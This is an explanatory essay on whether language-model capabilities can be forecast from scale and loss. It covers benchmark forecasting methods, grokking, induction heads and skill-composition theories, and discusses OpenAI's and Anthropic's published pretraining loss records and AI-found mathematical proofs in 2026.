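Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the team reset the last part of an existing one, Qwen2.5, and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10 percent of the data, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about 25 percent or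 higher. This suggests that part of a jump on an exam like MMLU can come from learning how to take a multiple-choice test.

Nobody knows whether the largest models split in this way, since no company would train dozens of copies to find out. If they do, chance would matter most for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn. A single very large run might then fail to produce one of these abilities when a second run with a different seed would have produced it.

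### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Some studies have tried to predict test scores directly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see whether scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tests (39 percent). On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

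Small changes in a study could also alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores in one study rose and fell as loss improved, while those in another followed a clean curve. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers set up their tests, and better methods might remove it.

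Apple's researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula for accuracy Q as a function of compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants that differ from test to test. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's programming scores. For multiple-choice tests, the team first corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25 percent on average, a score of 40 percent becomes 20 percent, because 40 is a fifth of the way from 25 to 100.

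Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Many earlier forecasters predicted loss first and then used it to predict accuracy. The team argues that errors build up over those two steps.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple team used a consistent training recipe, predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. They left out the lowest scores because these were noisy, so the method can't predict when an ability will first appear. A quarter of their training data was computer code and mathematics, which probably helped small models reach that threshold on those subjects. *Prescriptive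 Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly contrasts controlled experiments, where simple formulas often work, with realistic settings, where models trained by different methods often don't fit them.

A single formula may not fit every test, so Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores, using saved copies of publicly available models. Over 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models not included in its training data.

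### Forecasting from models that score near zero

To predict an ability before it appears, researchers need some sign of it in models that fail the test. They can let a small model try each problem thousands of times and count its rare successes, but this soon takes too much compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the model hints instead. A hint might be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models that almost never solve a problem alone can solve some with a hint, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints reveal more.

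The method relies on more help and more compute having similar effects. Suppose that revealing another tenth of a solution raises scores as much as ten times more compute does. A small model that has seen three-tenths of the solution should then score about as well as a model with a thousand times more compute and no hints. In practice, van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to all the small models at every level of help. They then use it to predict the score of a large model without help:

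score = F or L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), whichever is higher

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. F is the score of models too weak to make progress, L and A are the bottom and top of the curve, and the three β values set its position and steepness.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP solved 0.5 to 2 percent of GSM8K's problems, while the largest solved 25.9 percent. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP barely improved it. In this test, the hints came from a stronger model that had the solution and influenced each token the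 small model chose.

The team also made forecasts for released models such as Qwen and Gemma, on harder mathematics and expert-level questions. Across all the model families and tests, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve, fitted to two small models, predicted that a larger one would score close to 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

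A jump in score that looks sudden can therefore be predictable from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute. This is evidence for gradual growth, but it has limits. The team applied the method to models whose scores already existed, whereas OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecasts in advance. Delphi was also the only series in the study designed to measure the effects of scale. Random variation between training runs also affected the predictions, and the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used one seed at each size instead of several.

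### How far ahead researchers can predict

The best forecasts of test scores extend to models trained with about three orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 on programming problems that its small models sometimes solved, and van Adrichem and colleagues made one for school mathematics problems that their small models almost never solved. When the latter group tried to predict the largest Delphi model's score using only 0.03 percent of its compute, a gap of about three and a half orders of magnitude, the error grew to 6.6 points. A run six orders of magnitude larger than its predecessors would be far outside the range anyone has tested.

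The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on the kind of task as on how far ahead it looks. Forecasts work best for tasks with short answers that a computer can check and that small models sometimes get right. If small models nearly always fail, researchers need worked solutions to use as hints. These exist for school mathematics but not for an unsolved problem or a new line of research. Researchers might use similar, already solved problems instead, but they would have to assume that progress on those carries over. None of these methods would warn researchers of an ability they had not thought of and written a test for.

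## How a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning

Researchers can forecast a model's average loss much better than its abilities. One possible reason is that a model learns many separate skills, some of them suddenly, and averaging hides the jumps. If so, new kinds of capability could keep appearing without showing in the loss curve. Most of the evidence comes from small networks, where researchers can see what changed inside.

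### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They make three assumptions:

- A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
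- Training picks up the quanta in order of usefulness, starting with those that reduce the average loss most.
- The share of tokens that the k-th quantum helps to predict falls as a power of k, in proportion to 1/k^(1+a).

Suppose a is 0.4, each token depends on exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from 1 to 0. Then 32 percent of tokens depend on the most common skill, and the share falls quickly from each skill to the next.

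| Skills learned so far | Share of tokens that need the latest one | Fall in average loss from learning it | Average loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.00002 | 0.05 |

Nobody would notice the thousandth skill on a loss curve. On the few tokens that need it, though, the model's probability for the right answer jumps from 37 to 100 percent. To find the loss left after n skills, we add up the frequencies of all the skills still missing, which gives approximately

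loss left ∝ 1/n^a

When a is 0.4, learning ten times as many skills removes about 60 percent of the remaining loss. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills, so loss also falls as a power of model size, as in the Chinchilla law.

Data can limit learning too. If a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill, it must read about 49 million tokens to learn the thousandth skill in the table and about 780 billion to learn the millionth. By this reasoning, if the scaling exponent for size is a, the exponent for data is a/(1+a), which is always smaller. Chinchilla's published size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. But in the 2024 re-fit, the data exponent is larger than the size exponent, which contradicts the prediction.

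Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. Each input had 500 switches, only one of them on, followed by 100 random bits. That switch determined which three bits mattered, and the network had to predict whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. The same formula, with a set to 0.4, made some puzzles much more common than others. Networks with more neurons or more data solved more puzzles, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Each puzzle went abruptly from unsolved to solved, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

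The experiment shows that the mechanism works on data with the right structure. To see whether language has that structure, Michaud and colleagues examined models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a public series of language models. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, as height depends on many genes. They acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size.

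They also tried to identify individual skills. Using the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The team expected the size of the kth largest group to fall as 1/k^1.08, based on how loss fell with model size, and they measured 1/k^1.24. They estimated the uncertainty in the exponent to be at least 0.2, so the result fits their theory but would also fit many others.

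### Progress that the score doesn't show

The odd-or-even puzzles, known as parity problems, are hard because choosing nearly the right set of bits doesn't improve accuracy. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a network that has found two of the right bits and one wrong one still does no better than a coin flip.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many types of network on single puzzles of this kind. Most networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly until they made no errors. Training does not appear to have been a random search for the right set, because some runs would then have succeeded almost immediately, and none of a million did. Making the networks wider also eventually stopped speeding up learning, whereas a random search would have kept getting faster with more guesses at once.

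The networks were progressing steadily while their score stayed flat. On average, each training step adjusted the parameters for the relevant bits slightly more than the others, so the difference between them grew. Barak and colleagues proved that an idealised network spends almost all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49 percent.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues described another kind of delay, which they called grokking. A small network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then much later gets every new one right.

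In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. The training data, which it saw repeatedly, was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on the rest.

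The finished network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations. It does this at five different speeds of rotation, w, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five speeds

For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For wrong answers, they mostly cancel out.

Nanda and colleagues could then check how far this method had developed at any point in training. They kept only the five speeds in the network's output to see how well the method worked alone, and removed only those five to see how much the network still relied on memory. The network memorised the answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation method, but its performance on new sums hardly changed. Test performance rose sharply only after that, when weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, removed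 the memorised answers.

Grokking depends on the training conditions. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough data, they improved on old and new sums at the same time, though still sharply. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic-like tasks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a mathematical account of two-layer networks, also attributes the final stage to weight decay, which removes the rotation speeds the network doesn't need.

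Language models see most of their training text only a few times, so they have less chance to memorise everything first. But hidden progress doesn't require repetition, since Barak's networks received fresh examples at every step. Forecasters face a more serious problem. Nanda and colleagues had to take the five speeds from a finished network, so they could track the ability's growth only in hindsight and could not predict when the test score would rise. For an ability that no model has yet, researchers would have no finished network to study.

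### A sudden change in language models

Real language models go through at least one abrupt change during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces it to induction heads, a mechanism that repeats patterns from earlier in a text. An induction head finds earlier places where the current token occurred and makes whatever followed it more likely. For example, the name "Dursleys" appears several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and its last token is "leys". Once the name has appeared, a model with an induction head predicts "leys" after "Durs".

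The mechanism requires two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, in a later layer, uses these records to find which token followed the current one the last time it appeared.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, a gap that reflects how much a model learns from what it has just read. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as the induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models can't form these heads, and their gap showed no similar jump. When the team changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models showed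 the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. For large models the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 snapshots per training run.

This change produced a visible bump in the average loss because repeated text is so common. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on the same curve. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide the sudden learning of a rare skill, but not of a very common one.

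A sudden change during training doesn't have to cause a jump between small and large models. Induction heads formed at about the same point in models of very different sizes, only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training for the large ones. Afterwards, models of different sizes also gained about the same amount from context. Any modern language model passes this point early, so we can infer little from this result about what a larger run would add.

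*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found that, on a simplified task, a transformer stayed near 50 percent accuracy and then jumped to 99.99 percent as the heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that movement along only three directions among all the parameters of a simplified transformer accounts for the change. The time the heads take to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples that time. A forecaster would want a formula like this, but the team already knew which mechanism to look for.

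### Tasks that need several skills

An ability can also appear suddenly while every skill behind it improves gradually. Barak's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The success rate on a task that needs several skills at once rises in the same way. All-or-nothing scoring has the same mathematical effect, but here the task itself requires every step.

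*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tested whether image generators trained on artificial pictures could combine concepts in ways that were missing from the training data. This ability depended on the product of the generators' abilities on the separate concepts, so it appeared suddenly.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue from scaling laws that a model becomes competent at individual skills and at combinations of them at nearly the same scale. This would be remarkable because a thousand skills make about 8 trillion different sets of five, far too many for training text to cover.

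*Skill-Mix* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could combine language skills in ways that were not in its training text. It gave GPT-4 a topic and a random set of skills to use in a piece of text. With the most common skills excluded, GPT-4 fully succeeded about 12 percent of the time with five skills and 8 percent with six. The researchers estimated how often each skill and topic occurs in training text and calculated that if GPT-4 succeeded more than 11 percent of the time with five skills, more than a third of its successes would be new combinations. GPT-4 barely passed this threshold, and the calculation assumes that skills occur independently of each other, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

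Extra training, as well as greater scale, can help models combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained two much smaller models further on texts that combined skills. Both then succeeded more than 15 percent of the time with five skills from the training set, but less than 11 percent of the time with skills held back from training.

### When separate facts join up

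A model may also learn a general rule once it has seen enough separate facts. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to percolation, in which points are linked at random. At first the links form many small clusters. Past a certain number of links, the clusters merge and one soon contains a large share of the points.

In their example, a model reads that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. Because men and lawyers both walk, the model can infer that a lawyer might be stoic too, although it never read that. A telephone that only rings shares no property with either, so the model has no such basis for inferring that it might be stoic.

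With E things and K properties, the large cluster starts to form when the text has linked about √(E × K) pairs. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and by this formula the cluster would start to form once the text had linked about 400 of them.

Lubana and colleagues tested the theory by training a transformer on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon after it improved at other tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order. Later it began to learn which descriptions fit which things. It could have scored at most 20 percent on a test of this by remembering the pairs it had seen, but it reached 30 to 35 percent, so it must have inferred some pairs it had not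 seen.

The theory implies that with four times as many properties, this last stage should start after twice as much training, and it did. But the model started learning to unscramble descriptive sentences only after about eight times as much training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Even in a language they had designed themselves, they could predict when the model would learn the general structure but not when it would learn to use it in a particular task.

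### What a much larger run might learn

Suppose a training run used a million times more compute than its predecessor, with a thousand times more parameters and a thousand times more data. In the quanta theory, data would limit the number of skills learned more than parameters would. The new model would learn about 600 times as many skills with the exponent from the Pythia models, or about 170 times as many with Chinchilla's size exponent. Many would be new in kind, because the smaller model wouldn't have them. But the theory ranks skills by how often they help with prediction, and a rare skill could be a valuable method of proof or a piece of trivia.

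Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could predict when a skill will arrive by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That might work for a narrow skill, such as converting between two units, but nobody knows which skills most valuable work requires. Barak similarly argues that we often can't break a reasoning task into simpler parts until we have solved it.

Combinations could matter more than individual skills. If a model learned 600 times as many skills, the number of possible pairs would grow 360,000-fold. Even without any new skills, small improvements in reliability could turn a long task from nearly impossible to routine. The GPT-4 results are some evidence that large models combine skills in new ways, but they don't show how this ability would grow over several more orders of magnitude. The formulas for when a sudden change will happen, including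 those in the 2025 work, come from toy tasks.

If the extra compute came without new data, these theories would predict much smaller gains. In the quanta theory, no network, whatever its size, can learn a skill from too few examples. In the percolation theory, a model can't connect two groups of facts if nothing in the text links them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that new abilities might stop appearing once the data covers every kind of task people have written about. A model could get past that limit by reliably combining familiar skills to do things that nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning in post-training is another way past it, because it lets a model practise tasks that rarely appear in its training text.

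## What models gained as compute rose and loss fell

Nobody can yet run the experiment with a million times more compute, but every new model since GPT-2 has been a smaller version of that experiment. The results are hard to interpret because developers changed their data and methods while they added compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of many of their models, which makes it possible to partly separate the effects of pretraining from those of the later stages.

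### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 could continue a paragraph fluently but was of little use for anything else. GPT-3, trained with about a hundred times more compute, could learn simple tasks from a few examples. GPT-4, trained with roughly a hundred times more compute than GPT-3, passed professional exams and solved 67 percent of the Python exercises in HumanEval.

GPT-3 had solved none of those exercises, mostly because it had too little training on code. In 2021 OpenAI took a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, and trained it further on public code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 29 percent on its first attempts, so at least the first part of the gain came from the choice of data rather than from scale.

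Progress was much slower on François Chollet's grid puzzles, where memorisation helps little. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024.

### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *GPT 4.5* describes a convention in which each whole GPT number meant a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step suggested about a tenfold increase. The developers had reason to expect a lot from this. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, they regarded pretraining as compression. A model can predict unseen text well only if it has found the structure in it, so even a small fall in loss might change its behaviour a great deal.

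The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.876, and capability rose from 127 to 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, whose scores differ somewhat from Epoch AI's own.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because OpenAI had already released something better. The reasoning model o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, yet it scored 142.5. OpenAI had gained more by teaching a model to reason at length than by pretraining a much larger one. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token.

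GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning that made o1 a reasoning model, so its release tested only what a larger pretraining run could offer without that training. Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.5, a reasoning model from 2026, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. Pretraining of about the same quality could therefore support a far more useful model once the later training stages had improved.

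### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in November 2026 to persuade developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and reaches its limit more slowly than a benchmark score does. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested.

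overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's rounded figures for the first two models below. The more exact figures, and the capability scores, come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet about Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
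|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |

The third column gives each loss as a probability, which is e raised to the power of minus the loss. This probability is a geometric average, so a few very bad predictions lower it a lot. These losses are much lower than those from the Chinchilla law because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

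Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At a loss of 0.69, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, but there is no known reason why that point should matter.

Cotra, Denain and a colleague, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate and would take about nine months at the later one.

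Scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown instead. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, each year removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so loss falls by less each year. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude a year. If it had been tripling every year, it would have to grow more than 2,000-fold in a year.

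Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had neglected pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025, it put most of its effort into post-training and kept many of its models cheap to run. To allow for this, we can compare only the models that had the lowest loss of their time. Loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. On this comparison, the rate still rose about fourfold.

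Better methods could account for much of the rest. A METR employee who writes under the name Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks greater compute efficiency explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, we can't infer from the fall in loss how much a larger run would have achieved with unchanged methods.

### Anthropic's loss record

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing his company's curve. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so the two curves can be compared in shape but not in height. The table includes released models and three that Anthropic had used only internally.

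| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
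| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 24 percent, almost the same proportion as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic's record supports a much smaller acceleration in 2026 than OpenAI's. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, twice as fast, until the internal model of November 2026. The fall was slower among released models alone, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, had reached only 0.237.

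The Anthropic figures also offer a rough way to separate the effect of lower loss from that of later improvements. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 1.2 points higher than Fable 5.1, released that month, with a loss 0.010 lower. In September, it had an internal model that scored 4.4 points higher than Opus 5.5, with a loss 0.012 lower. Because the models in each pair date from about the same time, better post-training methods are less likely to explain the differences in score.

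Models with almost the same loss can still score differently. The internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and the later Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. Other improvements, such as better post-training, can therefore matter about as much as a lower loss. There are too few models here for a precise estimate, and an internal model may have had less post-training than a finished product.

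### Different capability at the same loss

Kaplan's main objection to using loss alone is that models such as GPT-4o and o3 can have nearly the same loss but very different scores. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also shared a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but no maximum.

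On Chollet's puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5 percent and an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times more computing power for its reasoning, o3 scored 87.5 percent. This improvement over GPT-4o is a jump by any of the usual definitions, and it came with almost no change in pretraining loss, though OpenAI had included the public training puzzles in o3's training. Most of the gain came without the extra computing power, but even then o3 reasoned for far longer than GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the longer reasoning it made possible.

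Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models puts a number on progress of this kind. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from two things, its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

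The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. According to the fit, scores at the same loss rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52 percent that Ivanov reports.

Reinforcement learning shouldn't be credited with all of those 6.9 points. The release date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including longer reasoning and perhaps training data that suits the benchmarks. The remaining half isn't due only to compute either, since better methods and data also lower loss.

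A given fall in loss also doesn't bring a fixed gain in capability. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If each further fall of 0.028 had added another ten points, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 50 points more than o3 from pretraining alone. The actual difference was 27 points, even though OpenAI had also improved its post-training.

The pace of capability gains also hasn't matched the pace at which loss fell. Epoch AI found that capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss fell several times faster, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. Developers may need time to turn a better base model into better products, and the newest points on the index may be harder to gain. OpenAI's record may also exaggerate how much pretraining improved.

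### Doubts about the measurements

One such doubt is about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that two equally capable models will have different losses if their vocabularies differ. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90 per token. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might split the same file into 950 longer tokens. An equally good model would then have an average loss of about 0.95 and look worse.

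This kind of error would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. It couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the opposite direction. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring loss per character. Ivanov adjusted his figures so they didn't depend on the tokenizer.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small. But every model predicted the same text, so an unusually difficult sample would raise all of their losses together. A more important limitation is that the sample consists entirely of code. Recent models have trained with more emphasis on code than older ones, so they could have improved on this sample without improving as much on other text.

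Toby Ord raised that objection and suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Ivanov's results partly address this, because his estimate hardly changed whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. But he was studying how loss relates to capability in open-weight models, so his results don't show that OpenAI's loss would have fallen as steeply on ordinary prose. Anthropic's milder acceleration is compatible with Ord's suspicion, although it is also some evidence against the idea that nothing happened in 2026.

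Routine training decisions can also change the measured loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could make a model's loss look worse, without weakening the finished model, by changing how quickly training slows at the end or by adding a second training goal. He was worried about companies evading a limit, but similar changes made for ordinary reasons would also make two generations of models harder to compare.

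OpenAI plotted loss against dates, which is the record's greatest weakness for judging what more compute would do. Raschka welcomed the record as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements, and asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside the company can tell whether loss fell because runs got larger or because the methods got better.

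We can't infer effective compute from the loss either, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss achievable on this code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with his measure. If each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss (the loss above the floor), as in the 2022 Chinchilla fit, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to about 17 times more effective compute with a floor of 0.5, but about 2,600 times more with a floor of 0.7.

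The record is also little help in predicting particular abilities. Pachocki linked a loss of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after the results had appeared, which fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capability would arrive at which loss. The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but it doesn't specify a capability, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. If loss kept falling at METR's estimated rate, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027.

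### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest candidates for a new kind of capability are the proofs that AI systems found in 2026. In early August, OpenAI published ten results found by an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Willison (2026), the problems had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

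One of the ten results settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns how large a shape without dents or holes can be if its centre of mass lies on a point of a grid and no other grid point is inside it. In two dimensions, the shape's area is at most 4.5 grid squares. Astra determined the maximum volume in every dimension.

Another problem concerns the largest number of guests at a party for whom every pair can be connected by a line in one of several colours without forming a triangle of a single colour. The maximum is five guests with two colours and 16 with three. Astra proved that it grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

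A third result is about games in which two players who can't communicate answer questions from a referee. The players may share entangled particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that no ordinary plan could. If they can't be certain of winning one game, their chance of winning many games played at once should shrink quickly as the number of games grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of that number. Astra proved that it shrinks exponentially.

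Researchers had to try the same problems with older models to find out whether these abilities were new in kind. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Levent Alpoge gave the problems to Anthropic's Fable, with a general prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. These included Ehrhart's conjecture, which Fable solved with essentially the same argument as Astra. Fable and OpenAI's earlier model Sol also proved the existence of non-sofic groups, another of the ten results.

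A model that was already available could therefore have produced at least half of Astra's results. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* had similarly argued, about an earlier OpenAI result in 2026, that the company should have tested its existing models before presenting the discovery as a step up in capability. The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought that the real steps in mathematics had been o3 and Sol, and that the rest was gradual scaling.

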